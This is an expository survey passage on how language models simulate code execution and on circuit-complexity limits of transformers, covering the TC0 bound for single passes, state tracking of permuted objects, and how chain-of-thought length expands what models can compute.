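| With a line-by-line trace | 87.7% | 497 |
| With free reasoning in ordinary language | 94.3% | 1,164 |

Free reasoning was the most accurate method but used more than twice as many tokens as a trace. Before reinforcement learning, tracing was more accurate, at 87.3% compared with 83.3% for free reasoning. Reinforcement learning then trained the model to reason freely about coding and mathematics problems, which raised free reasoning's accuracy by 11 points and left tracing's almost unchanged.

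Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, examined where this model's traces fail. Strings made up 46% of the outputs on CRUXEval but 73% of the wrong answers. Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. The characters "-." form one token on their own, but inside "a-.-.b" they merge with their neighbours into different tokens, so the model has trouble finding where to split the text. Long traces could also reach the length limit before finishing. In a separate test with long sequences of variable swaps, the model's main mistake was writing the wrong next line of code. When Rahmani supplied the correct lines, the model still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 steps.

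Some later projects do not record every line. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) inserts 15 to 25 recording points into each program and collects the values there. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) trains models to predict the program's state after a debugger command, such as stopping at a chosen line or stepping into a function. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite raw traces as prose, which can sum up a repetitive loop in a sentence. Training on these descriptions raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on CRUXEval from 48.5% to 75.5%.

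Learning to trace has helped much less with writing code. The 2021 model solved 54% of MBPP problems after trace training, compared with 62% for the original model. Adding traces to the smaller versions of Code World Model barely changed the share of real software problems they solved, from 18.6% to 18.4%. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also found no conclusive gain.

### Current models on longer runs

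Reasoning models now predict the output of short programs well without special trace formats. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models on 427 programs with ordinary, extreme and invalid inputs, and found accuracies between 85% and 98%.

Longer runs are harder to predict. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) built 400 test cases from Python and C++ programs, mostly contest solutions, and gave the models no tools. In each case, the model must predict the output of a short run and a longer run of the same program. It must also predict the values of certain variables at two points in the longer run, one inside a loop and one just after it. In one case, the program goes through the loop 5 times in the short run and 1,002 times in the longer one.

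| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
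| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without reasoning, even GPT-5.6 Sol got fewer than half of the short runs right. With reasoning, its accuracy fell from 93.0% on short runs to 77.0% on long ones. Length may not be the only cause of the drop, because a different input can also produce larger numbers or make the program take a different path. The hardest cases all came from one library routine for network problems. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and the other models answered none correctly.

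The models predicted the final output of a long run more accurately than the values of variables partway through it. A model that steps through the whole program should compute those values before it reaches the output, but one that finds a formula or recognises a well-known algorithm can give the output without them, as in the doubling program above. Chen and colleagues point out that we cannot tell from accuracy alone which method a model uses. The variable questions are also harder because they require several values at once in a fixed format.

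### Tracing compared with running the code

An interpreter gives the exact output of most short programs in a fraction of a second, and interpreters produced the traces that these models learned from. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses by simulating code instead of running it. They gave six mostly small models problems from 40 algorithmic tasks. The models solved 17.2% of the problems by reasoning in ordinary language and 17.4% by writing a program and simulating it in text, so setting out the steps in code worked no better than in prose. Running the same programs in Python solved 48.8%.

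The difference between simulating and running comes from the cases where only one of them gave the right answer:

48.84 − 17.37 = 33.08 − 1.61 = 31.47 percentage points.

In 33.08% of cases only running the program worked, and in 1.61% only simulating it did. Simulation can succeed when the program is faulty, because the model may ignore the fault or answer from the question itself, but this was too rare to make much difference. Tong and colleagues found broadly the same pattern with some leading models on a smaller set of problems.

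A model can also call a tool for part of its reasoning. Abdollahi and colleagues sorted the mistakes in their models' traces into nine types, including skipped statements and misread inputs. Letting the model use a tool for one type, calculation errors, corrected 58% of those failures.

Maimon and colleagues note that running code is not always practical, because a program may be incomplete or depend on software that is hard to install, and some machine-learning tasks take up to nine hours to run. They trained Code World Model to predict what its own programs would do and to revise them when the predicted output was wrong. On 282 competition problems, its first attempts solved 57.8%. Revising them using its own predictions raised this to 63.2%, compared with 65.3% when it could see the real outputs. A version trained only to solve problems, without feedback, reached 60.8%, so the net benefit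 of simulation was a modest 2.4 percentage points.

The procedure also depended on the training. When Maimon and colleagues used it with Qwen3-32B, which had no such training, the model often mispredicted the outputs and ignored the feedback, and its score fell by 10.6 points. Even their trained models struggled with heavy calculation, such as multiplying large numbers or taking logarithms. All the problems were single-file programs that an interpreter could run easily, so the results don't show whether simulation helps in large software projects, where avoiding a run would save the most.

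## What a single pass cannot compute

A model that must answer in one pass can predict a long-running program's output only if the program has a shallow equivalent, such as the formula x × 2<sup>n</sup> for a loop that doubles x n times. Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies which problems have shallow equivalents and which seem to have none. Its results apply to transformers because a fixed stack of layers works much like a circuit of fixed depth.

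### Circuits and their depth

A circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates. Each gate reads some bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses a single bit. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures serial depth in gates instead of layers.

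A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs vary in length needs a separate circuit for each length n. In the classes below, circuit size may grow like any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, but not like 2<sup>n</sup>.

| Class | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that can read any number of inputs | Adding two numbers |
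| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 | Parity |
| NC1 | Depth that grows with log n, with gates that read at most two inputs | Evaluating a nested true-or-false formula |
| P | Anything an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps | Solving linear equations |

Circuits with majority gates can compute parity (whether a list has an odd number of 1s), but AC0 circuits cannot. With some constant inputs, a majority gate can test whether at least k entries in the list are 1. A circuit can run this test for every k at once, find the k for which "at least k" is true and "at least k + 1" is false, and check whether that k is odd. This takes only a few layers of gates, however long the list is.

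Each class contains the ones above it. AC0 is provably smaller than TC0, but Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has proved even that TC0 is smaller than P.

### From layers to gates

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that in one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. The proof turns the transformer into a threshold circuit, piece by piece. It assumes that the vector at each position holds c × log₂ n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant, which is enough to record a few positions in the text but not to store all of it.

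A vector of c log₂ n bits has only 2<sup>c log₂ n</sup> = n<sup>c</sup> possible values, so a circuit can compute any function of it as a lookup table. One AND gate detects each possible value, and one OR gate per output bit combines the AND gates for the values where that bit should be 1. Including the NOT gates, the circuit has depth 3 for any function. The number of table entries is polynomial in n, and is about a million for 1,024 tokens and c = 2.

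One transformer layer then takes five stages:

| Stage | Depth |
|---|---|
| Look up the attention score for every pair of positions | 3 |
| Add up each position's scores, to turn them into weights | d<sub>⊕</sub> |
| Look up each vector multiplied by its weight | 3 |
| Add up the weighted vectors | d<sub>⊕</sub> |
| Look up the result of the feed-forward network | 3 |

Here d<sub>⊕</sub> is the depth needed to add n numbers of this size. AND and OR gates alone cannot do it in fixed depth, but threshold gates can, which is why the result is TC0 and not AC0. Turning the tokens into vectors takes another 3, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth

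3 + (9 + 2d<sub>⊕</sub>) × L.

For 50 layers that is 453 + 100d<sub>⊕</sub>. The length of the text does not appear, so a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper. (The earlier formula for operations in a pass did include log₂ S, because it allowed only operations on a few numbers at a time. A threshold gate can read any number of inputs.)

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that one program with very little memory can generate the circuits for all input lengths. If a single program didn't have to generate them all, the circuits could have answers built in, even answers that no algorithm can compute.

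Earlier limits applied to hard attention, where each position reads only from the highest-scoring position instead of averaging over many. Merrill and Sabharwal recount that Michael Hahn in 2020 and Yiding Hao and colleagues in 2022 showed such transformers are too weak even to compute a majority. Hahn fixed a small share of the input so that the model attends mostly to that share. The output then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, so the model cannot compute parity, which depends on all of them. Deployed models average over positions, so this argument does not directly apply to them.

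### Five cups

Suppose five cups, labeled A to E, stand in a row and someone swaps two of them at a time. The model reads the list of swaps and must give the final order.

| Places swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| 1 and 2 | D C E B A |

Someone who follows the swaps one by one has to remember only the current order, which is one of 120. This is an example of state tracking, which means keeping a record of a situation through a sequence of changes. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show that the same puzzle occurs in Python programs that swap variables, in stories where people trade objects, and in chess games recorded as the start and end squares of each move. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) finds it in videos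 of identical objects changing places.

Theorists doubt that any fixed-depth threshold circuit can solve the puzzle for every number of swaps. Their reason is a theorem that David Barrington published in 1989, which shows that moves of five objects can imitate logic gates. To imitate x AND y, choose two rearrangements P and Q and carry out four moves:

1. Apply P if x is 1.
2. Apply Q if y is 1.
3. Undo P if x is 1.
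4. Undo Q if y is 1.

If either bit is 0, the moves cancel and the cups end where they started. If both are 1, the cups end in a different arrangement, provided P and Q are chosen so that the order of the moves matters. That rearrangement can serve as P or Q in the next gate, so the method can imitate a circuit many gates deep. Each level of gates makes the sequence four times as long, so a circuit of depth k needs about 4<sup>k</sup> moves. In NC1, k grows only with log n, so the number of moves stays polynomial. With four cups or fewer, the method fails after a few levels because the nested moves always cancel, and tracking four cups is in TC0.

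The five-cup puzzle is therefore NC1-complete, which means it belongs to NC1 and every other problem in NC1 can be rewritten as an instance of it. If a fixed-depth threshold circuit could solve it for all n, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, but most theorists think they are different.

Merrill and colleagues trained several kinds of network to track rearrangements of five objects. A single-layer recurrent network learned the task, but transformers with a fixed number of layers did not. State-space models such as Mamba also failed. These models carry a state along the text but can still be trained in parallel, and the team proved that they, like transformers, are confined to TC0. This fits a conjecture in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. The conjecture may be too broad, though, because Merrill and colleagues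 also found that a small change lets state-space models track five objects with similar parallelism. Transformers also did worse than recurrent networks on easier kinds of tracking, which suggests that part of their difficulty comes from training.

### Combining swaps in pairs

The swaps can be combined in pairs instead of followed one at a time. The first two swaps in the table together give the rearrangement 3 2 5 4 1, meaning place 1 receives the cup from place 3, place 2 keeps its own, and so on. The last two give 4 1 3 2 5. Both rearrangements can be worked out at the same time, without knowing where any cup is. Combining them gives 4 3 5 2 1, or D C E B A, as before.

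With n swaps, the first round combines neighbouring pairs, leaving n/2 rearrangements. The next round leaves n/4, and after about log₂ n rounds there is one. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. Each combination can be looked up in a fixed table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 cases, so a round has the same depth however long the sequence is.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can handle an input of length n in any task that needs only a fixed number of possible states. A looped version, which repeats one block of 8 layers and ends with 9 others, uses 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9. Solving either formula for n gives an input length that a model with a given number of layers can certainly handle.

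| Layers | Updates the construction can handle |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64 |
| 50 | 2,048 |
| 61 | 16,384 |
| 80 | 262,144 |

(The paper's introduction has higher figures, 107 for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, because it leaves out the rounding.) So in principle, a model as deep as DeepSeek-V4-Pro could track five cups through thousands of swaps in one pass.

The paper similarly shows that 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers are enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. A small model with 32 layers could therefore handle 128 points. But the construction also needs n³ padding tokens, or about 2.1 million for 128 points, so the layer count alone can make the task look more practical than it is.

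The paper tested whether training finds such solutions by training transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects. The models had to give the combined rearrangement after every step, and the paper measured how many steps into a sequence they stayed at least 95% accurate. In models with 6 to 24 layers, doubling that number of steps took about 4.8 more layers. The fitted line puts a 6-layer model at about 23 steps and a 24-layer model at about 310. Increasing width helped far less; doubling the vector length of a 6-layer model added only about seven steps.

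The slope is close to the proof's 4 layers per doubling, but the trained models handled longer sequences than the proof guarantees, and for 24 layers it guarantees only 16 steps. A layer in a trained model may combine more than two rearrangements at a time.

### Where addition, multiplication and programs fall

The school method for addition passes each carry to the next column, but a circuit can find all the carries at once. A column sends out a carry if its own digits add up to 10 or more. It also does so if a column further right produces a carry and every column from there on passes it along, which happens when the digits add up to at least 9:

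r<sub>i</sub> = OR over all j ≤ i of (g<sub>j</sub> AND p<sub>j+1</sub> AND … AND p<sub>i</sub>).

Here g<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the digits in column j add up to at least 10, and p<sub>k</sub> is 1 if those in column k add up to at least 9. For 4,444 + 5,556, the units add up to 10 and the other three columns to 9, so the circuit finds all four carries at once. Engineers call this carry look-ahead. Adding two 100-digit numbers takes 5,050 of these AND combinations, but the depth is the same as for two-digit numbers, so addition is in AC0.

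Merrill and Sabharwal note that multiplying two long numbers lies outside AC0. A circuit can compute all the products of single digits at once, but it then has to add many rows of numbers, which involves counting. Threshold gates are enough for this, and Merrill and colleagues cite a proof that TC0 circuits can even multiply n numbers of n bits each.

TC0 is only an upper limit, so a task's membership in it does not by itself mean that a transformer can do the task. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, Li and colleagues closed most of this gap by proving that fixed-depth transformers can compute everything in TC0 if the length of their vectors can grow polynomially with the length of the input. The problem's complexity class therefore does not explain why leading models still fail at five-digit multiplication without written steps. The 2-layer model that learned four-digit multiplication after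 a change in training also suggests that the complexity class is not the cause.

A short program without loops can represent any circuit, with one line of code per gate, such as "c = a and b". Predicting the program's output means evaluating the circuit. That problem is P-complete, so any computation with a polynomial number of steps can be rewritten as an instance of it. If a fixed number of parallel stages were enough to predict the output of any such program, they would be enough for all of these computations, and TC0 would equal P.

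| Task | Complexity | Can a fixed number of layers do it at every length? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | AC0 | Yes, given enough width |
| Multiplying two numbers | TC0 | Yes, given enough width |
| Tracking four cups | TC0 | Yes, given enough width |
| Tracking five cups | NC1-complete | Only if TC0 = NC1 |
| Running any polynomial-time program | P-complete | Only if TC0 = P |

If the number of layers grows with log n, a transformer can solve the five-cups problem but probably can't handle programs in general. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* notes that such a transformer can't solve P-complete problems unless every problem in P can be solved in parallel with very little depth, which few theorists expect. Individual programs can still be easy, like the doubling loop. The Python functions in common tests are mostly short and ordinary, so a wrong prediction on one of them doesn't show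 that the function lacks a shortcut.

### What the limit depends on

The TC0 result assumes a certain precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta list how the upper limit changes with the attention and the number of bits.

| Attention | Bits per number | Limit for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, to a single position | Any | AC0 |
| Averaging | Fixed | AC0 |
| Averaging | Growing with log n | TC0 |

Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16, so strictly they belong in the second row and cannot compute parity at every length. But a model with fixed precision also cannot spread its attention evenly over arbitrarily long text, so theorists usually allow log₂ n bits for a text of n tokens, or about 20 bits for a million tokens. Unlimited precision could make transformers much more powerful, but no hardware provides it.

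The conclusion about the five cups also depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Merrill and colleagues state that no problem in P has been proved to lie outside TC0, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reports that no strong limits are known even for threshold circuits of depth three. The best results are for depth two. Nag (2026) shows in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* that circuits of this depth need nearly n³ wires to solve a certain very hard problem. To prove that a problem lies outside TC0, one would have to show that no power of n is enough wires at any fixed depth.

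AI systems have recently made progress on related questions. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli et al., 2026) gives 3.5n gates as the strongest lower bound then available for any problem in P on unrestricted circuits. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model has since proved the first lower bound that grows faster than n, for checking whether all entries in a list are different. This does not separate TC0 from NC1, because a fixed-depth circuit can do the check by comparing every pair at once. OpenAI and Anthropic also published proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026 (Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*), but these concern arithmetic circuits and also leave the question open.

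### A limit without a conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit that needs no unproved assumption. Their task is a chain of lookups. The prompt contains a series of tables and ends with a query, and each lookup after the first uses the previous result and another part of the query:

i<sub>1</sub> = f<sub>1</sub>(w<sub>1</sub>), i<sub>2</sub> = f<sub>2</sub>(w<sub>2</sub>, i<sub>1</sub>), …, i<sub>L</sub> = f<sub>L</sub>(w<sub>L</sub>, i<sub>L−1</sub>).

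The tables appear in the reverse of the order the model needs them, and the earlier ones are much larger. The query comes last, so the positions that hold the tables cannot attend to it and cannot prepare the right entry in advance. The last positions cannot copy whole tables either, because each position can receive only a limited number of bits per layer. They have to look up one entry, use the result to choose the next, and look that up in a later layer.

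Chen, Peng and Wu treat this as a conversation in which each layer is one round of messages. After each round, they find a large set of possible tables that would all have produced the same messages so far. If the set is still large at the end, it contains tables with different correct answers that the model cannot tell apart. An L-layer model therefore fails at a chain of L lookups whenever

H × d × p ≤ n<sup>1/2<sup>4L</sup></sup>,

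where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d is the length of the vectors each head uses, and p is the number of bits per number. One more layer is enough for a small model to succeed, and so is a single layer that writes down its intermediate results.

The argument depends on each position being unable to see later ones. If every position could see the whole text, about log L layers would be enough, and proving a comparable limit for such models would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

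### Large models and short inputs

All these limits concern inputs that grow without bound. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated how long a prompt must be before the lookup theorem applies to Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers. The number of tokens in the shortest such prompt would take more than 10<sup>34</sup> digits to write. The theorem shows that extra layers and written steps can be necessary, but it does not apply to any prompt a person could send.

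The TC0 result does not give a number of swaps at which a model must fail. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no training can produce a 50-layer model that tracks five cups through every possible number of swaps. But 50 layers are enough for 2,048 swaps, and no theorem shows that they fail at 2,049. A failure at 30 swaps would have to come from training, the model's width, or layers used for other things.

Kurtulush tested whether serial depth matters even at ordinary lengths. He gave three open models, with 28 to 64 layers, 800 questions from each of four benchmarks and a smaller set of programming tasks. When a tight limit on answer length left almost no room for working, accuracy fell steadily as questions needed more sequential steps, but it hardly depended on the number of steps when the models wrote them out. Writing out the steps raised scores by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics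 problems and by at most 4.6 points on two sets of mostly factual questions.

A shortage of serial depth would produce that pattern, but the theory does not explain it. The study labels the mathematics sets P-complete, but one of them, GSM8K, consists of word problems with only two to eight steps, and a finite set of short problems is not P-complete. The smallest of the three models has 28 layers, so it would run out of depth on eight steps only if each step took more than three layers. That is possible, but accuracy scores cannot confirm it. The models may also never have learned to chain these steps internally. The link between layers and length is much clearer in the experiments of *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, which kept the task the same and changed only the size of the model.

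## How computing power grows with the number of written steps

Writing intermediate tokens lets a transformer exceed the fixed serial depth of one forward pass, but the number of tokens it writes limits the added depth. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore classify problems by the number of tokens a transformer needs to solve them. Each decoding step is one forward pass, which adds one token to the text. CoT(t(n)) is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some transformer can solve inputs of every length n in at most a constant times t(n) decoding steps. For example, a problem is in CoT(n) if a transformer can solve it by writing at most a fixed number of tokens per input token.

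### Simulating a Turing machine

To find out what these classes contain, theorists compare transformers with Turing machines, which are minimal models of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head positioned over one cell, and a state from a fixed list. At each step it reads the symbol under the head, and a fixed table of rules determines the next state, the symbol to write and which way the head moves. Turing machines can carry out any algorithm an ordinary computer can, with at most a polynomial slowdown. TIME(t(n)) is the class of problems that some Turing machine solves in at most a constant times t(n) steps.

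To check whether a row of brackets is balanced, a machine can find the first closing bracket, cross it out, go back to the nearest opening bracket, cross that out too, and repeat.

| State | Reads ( | Reads ) | Reads x | Reads a blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search | go right | write x, go left, change to match | go right | go left, change to check |
| match | write x, go right, change to search | (never happens) | go left | reject |
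| check | reject | (never happens) | go left | accept |

A transformer can imitate the machine by writing one token per step. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the head's move. If the input is a single pair of brackets in cells 1 and 2, the run takes eight steps.

| Step | State | Cell | Symbol read | Source of the symbol | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | 1 | ( | prompt | search, (, right |
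| 2 | search | 2 | ) | prompt | match, x, left |
| 3 | match | 1 | ( | step 1 | search, x, right |
| 4 | search | 2 | x | step 2 | search, x, right |
| 5 | search | 3 | blank | nothing written there | check, blank, left |
| 6 | check | 2 | x | step 4 | check, x, left |
| 7 | check | 1 | x | step 3 | check, x, left |
| 8 | check | 0 | blank | nothing written there | accept |

The text contains a list of changes to the tape, but never a copy of it. The current state is in the latest token, but the model has to compute the head's position and the symbol under it. *Transformers with intermediate steps* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes, explains how. The model adds up the head's moves so far to get the current cell, finds the most recent step that wrote in that cell, and takes the symbol from that step's token. If no step has written there, it takes the symbol from the prompt. A feed-forward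 network then applies the table of rules.

Attention does the searching. Let h be the current cell, i the current position in the text, and p<sub>j</sub> the cell that the token at position j wrote in. The chapter gives that token the attention score

p<sub>j</sub>(2h − p<sub>j</sub>) + j / (2(i + 1)).

The first part equals h² − (h − p<sub>j</sub>)², so it is highest when the cells match and at least 1 lower when they don't. The second part is always below ½, so it only breaks ties, in favour of later tokens. At step 6 the head is on cell 2. Steps 2 and 4 both wrote there and get 4 from the first part, while steps 1, 3 and 5 wrote in neighbouring cells and get 3. The second part then gives step 4 a higher total than step 2 because step 4 is more recent.

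One difficulty is that attention computes averages, not sums, so adding up the moves gives h divided by the number of positions. Transformers also rescale their vectors at each layer, which makes it hard to store a number that keeps growing. Merrill and Sabharwal's solution is to store h as a direction:

φ(h) = (h, 1, −h, −1) / √(2h² + 2).

Dividing both h and 1 by the same number leaves this direction unchanged, so the model can compute it from the averages. To compare cells q and k, attention multiplies their vectors:

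φ(q) · φ(k) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which is 1 if q = k and less than 1 otherwise. With this device, which Merrill and Sabharwal call the layer-norm hash, a transformer simulates t steps of a Turing machine with t decoding steps, so TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)).

Pérez and colleagues had already shown that transformers can simulate Turing machines if there is no limit on how much they can write. But their model had a separate encoder for the input, a non-standard form of attention, and position numbers that grow without bound. Merrill and Sabharwal use the decoder-only design of today's language models, with smaller modifications, and count how many written steps the simulation takes.

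### Writing down the cups

For some problems, the machine can read its input once from left to right and never needs to write on the tape. All it has to remember is its state. Theorists call such a machine a finite automaton, and the yes-or-no problems that these machines solve are the regular languages. The five-cup puzzle is of this kind, with one state for each of the 120 arrangements. For the four swaps in the earlier example, the scratchpad is

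C B A D E → C B E D A → C D E B A → D C E B A.

If each arrangement is a single token, the model writes one token per swap. Each pass finds the latest arrangement and the next swap, then looks up the result. With 120 arrangements and 10 possible swaps, there are 1,200 cases to look up. The same few layers work for four swaps or a million, whereas the one-pass construction from the previous section needs four more layers every time the number of swaps doubles. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that n + 1 decoding steps are enough for any regular language.

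Li and colleagues trained small transformers on rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing one object out of five. Models that wrote each intermediate arrangement could solve the task. The written arrangements also gave these models more to learn from, so they trained a third group to predict the intermediate arrangements without reading them back. This group had the same information but no additional depth, and did worse than the models with a scratchpad, especially with few layers.

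### What each budget allows

To find an upper limit, Merrill and Sabharwal reverse the simulation and let a Turing machine imitate the transformer. With n input tokens and t written ones, there are n + t passes, and each compares the newest position with at most n + t others. That makes at most (n + t)² ≤ 2(n² + t²) comparisons, each of which is quick. Together with the first simulation, this gives

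TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²),

where the right-hand side leaves out logarithmic factors. There is also a limit on memory. The Turing machine has to store the t written tokens, and it needs roughly log n further cells to work through a pass, so CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

| Decoding steps | Enough for | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some problems in TC0 | TC0 |
| About log n | No known additional problem | Logarithmic memory |
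| About n | All regular languages, and anything a Turing machine does in linear time | About n² time and n cells of memory |
| About n² | Finding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links | About n⁴ time and n² cells of memory |
| Any polynomial number | Everything in P | P |

Logarithmic memory is enough for a few counters or pointers into the input. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem for which log n written steps would help, and Li and colleagues' argument explains why they may add so little. If each written token is 0 or 1, there are only 2<sup>log₂ n</sup> = n possible traces of length log₂ n. A circuit can check all n traces at once, keep the one the model would have written, and read off its answer. This multiplies the circuit's size by n but adds only a fixed amount of depth, so the problem stays in TC0.

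Adding layers helps more than adding the same number of written tokens when a transformer has to track five cups as they are swapped. About log n layers are enough to follow the cups through n swaps, but a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do it by writing log n tokens, unless the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 are equal.

With about n steps, a transformer can follow any fixed-state process, but it probably cannot handle all context-free languages, which describe nested structures such as the grammar of most programming languages. Merrill and Sabharwal show that linear steps are enough for all of these languages only if some algorithm can parse them in roughly quadratic time, and the best known algorithms are slower.

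With polynomially many written steps, transformers solve exactly the problems in P. This was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. Earlier in 2023, Feng and colleagues showed that written steps help with a particular problem in modular arithmetic that a single pass probably cannot solve. The result for P is more general and covers every problem solvable in polynomial time, including predicting the output of any polynomial-time program. Many of these problems would still be impractical to solve this way, since n³ steps for an input of 1,000 tokens would be a billion tokens.

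The middle column of the table is about expressivity, meaning that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. For example, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, wrote a program that converts a Turing machine directly into transformer weights, without training. The limits in the right-hand column apply to trained models too.

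### Why more steps solve more problems

The bounds above leave a gap. They place CoT(n) somewhere between linear and quadratic time, so they don't rule out that n written tokens are as powerful as n². Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, ruled it out. They proved that

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)<sup>1+ε</sup>)

for every ε > 0, where ⊊ means that the class on the right contains everything on the left and more. The budget r(n) has to be at least n, easy to compute, and free of sudden jumps. So n<sup>1.01</sup> steps, for instance, solve problems that n steps cannot.

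Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a similar theorem for Turing machines in 1965. The usual proof constructs a machine that simulates every faster machine and then gives the opposite answer. Le and colleagues did not take this route because there is no clean way for one transformer to read a description of another and run it. They started from the known simulations instead:

CoT(n) ⊆ TIME(n³) ⊆ CoT(n³) ⊆ TIME(n⁹) ⊆ CoT(n⁹).

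TIME(n³) and TIME(n⁹) both lie between CoT(n) and CoT(n⁹), and the 1965 theorem shows that TIME(n³) is smaller than TIME(n⁹). A transformer can therefore solve more problems with n⁹ steps than with n.

To narrow the gap from n⁹ to n², suppose that transformers could solve in n steps every problem they can solve in n² steps. Take any problem that a transformer solves in n³ steps.

1. Add n<sup>1.5</sup> stars to the end of each input. The new length N is roughly n<sup>1.5</sup>, so n³ steps are now only N² steps. With n = 100, there are 1,000 stars, and a million steps are 1,000².
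2. By the assumption, some transformer solves the padded problem in about N steps.
3. A new transformer receives the original input, writes the n<sup>1.5</sup> stars itself, and continues as the transformer from step 2 would. In total it writes about 2n<sup>1.5</sup> tokens, which for long inputs is fewer than n².

Any problem that takes n³ steps would then take at most n². Repeating the argument would reduce n⁵ and then n⁹ in the same way, which contradicts the earlier result. With n<sup>1.01</sup> in place of n², ten rounds of the argument are enough.

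Complexity theorists have long used this kind of padding for Turing machines, but a transformer's attention makes it harder. In step 1, the stars would change every average the model computes, so Le and colleagues had to build a transformer that ignores them. The transformer also has to copy the vector at the last real symbol to the end of the padding so that it starts writing from the right place. The method fails for budgets smaller than n, and it is still unknown whether more steps always help at those budgets. The theorem gives no example of an everyday problem that needs the extra steps.

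### Circuits, rounding and summaries

All these results depend on how theorists model a transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits per number grow with the logarithm of the text's length, and their simulation uses attention that averages over only the highest-scoring positions. Li and colleagues keep the number of bits fixed, as in real models, but let the vectors grow slightly longer. They prove that T written tokens are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates.

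Each scratchpad token is the value of one gate in a circuit. Suppose the circuit has two inputs, a NOT gate on the first, and an AND gate that combines the NOT gate's output with the second input. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the NOT gate gives 1 and the AND gate gives 1, so the scratchpad is 1 1. A vector for each position specifies which gate comes next and where its inputs are. Attention fetches the input values, and a feed-forward network applies the gate. Once the model has written a value, every later pass can use it from the first layer, however deep the circuit is.

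The circuit is therefore built into the position vectors, and each input length needs its own circuit. With polynomially many steps, these transformers can solve every problem in P/poly, a class that contains P and some problems that no algorithm can solve, because the answers for each length can be built in. Brösamle and Eckstein report that the number of parameters also grows slightly faster than the number of Turing machine steps to simulate. In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, the same weights work for every length, but the numbers need more bits. For cells 100 and 101, the layer-norm hash gives a product only about five billionths below 1, which a standard 32-bit number would round to exactly 1.

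Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Jiang and colleagues proved in 2026 that softmax transformers with fixed weights can simulate any Turing machine, but their traces can be exponentially longer than the machine's run. Brösamle and Eckstein keep the traces short by letting the model grow slowly. The table shows how each construction grows for a run of t steps.

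| Construction | Layers | Vector length | Bits per number | Tokens written | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Fixed | Fixed | log t | t | Highest scores only |
| Li and colleagues | Fixed | log t | Fixed | t log t | Softmax |
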